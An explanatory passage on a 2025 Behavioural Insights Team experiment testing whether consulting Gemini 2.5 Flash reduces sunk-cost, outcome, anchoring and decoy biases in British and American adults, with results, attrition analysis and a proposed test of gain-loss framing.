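An assistant might also protect people from framing if it detects a trick that the user has missed in a question. There is some evidence that models can reduce related errors. In *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a British organisation that applies behavioural research to policy, tested this on 3,793 adults in Britain and the United States. One group had no model, another could choose to consult Gemini 2.5 Flash, and a third had to send it at least one message before answering. A fourth also had to consult it, but the model was instructed to encourage reflection instead of giving answers.

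The clearest improvements came in the group that had to consult the ordinary model:

| Bias | What the researchers varied | Effect without a model | Effect with a required consultation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | Whether a hotel room had already cost $300 or $30, when a better room was free | 29 points | 16 points |
| Outcome bias | Whether the better of two routes had happened to make a driver late | 32 points | 10 points |
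| Anchoring | Whether a question about daily births in the US mentioned 100 or 50,000 | 24,000 births | 2,000 births |

The first two rows give the difference in the share of people who made the worse choice, and the third gives the difference in the median estimate.

Many people dropped out of the slower conditions. Without a model, 94% finished, compared with 70% of those who had to consult one. This difference cannot easily explain the lower bias among people who consulted a model, even if those who left were more prone to bias. For the model to have made no difference to outcome bias, the extra 24% who left would have to have shown an effect of about 96 points, when the average without a model was 32. For sunk costs, they would have to have shown an effect of about 67 points.

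The model may have helped mainly by supplying the answer. Participants could use it to find out roughly how many babies are born each day, which would make the number in the question irrelevant. This would fit with the finding that participants who had used the model did no better than the others when they later faced similar problems about sunk costs and decoys without it.

On one problem, consulting the model made participants more biased. They chose between magazine subscriptions, and half of them saw an extra option, a print subscription that cost the same as print and online access together. Such a decoy is supposed to make the combined offer look better. It had this effect on participants who had to consult the model, but not on those without it. In BIT's own trials, the model sometimes explained that the decoy pushes people towards the combined offer, then recommended that offer as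 the most logical choice.

BIT did not test gain and loss framing, which could be a harder case. Someone who asks a model about the disease problem would normally repeat the wording they had read, so the model would receive the same frame. If it also recommended the sure option when the problem mentioned lives saved, its advice would reinforce the user's first reaction. Researchers could test this by giving people either version of the problem with no model, a model that answers directly, or a model that first restates the options in terms of both survivors and deaths.
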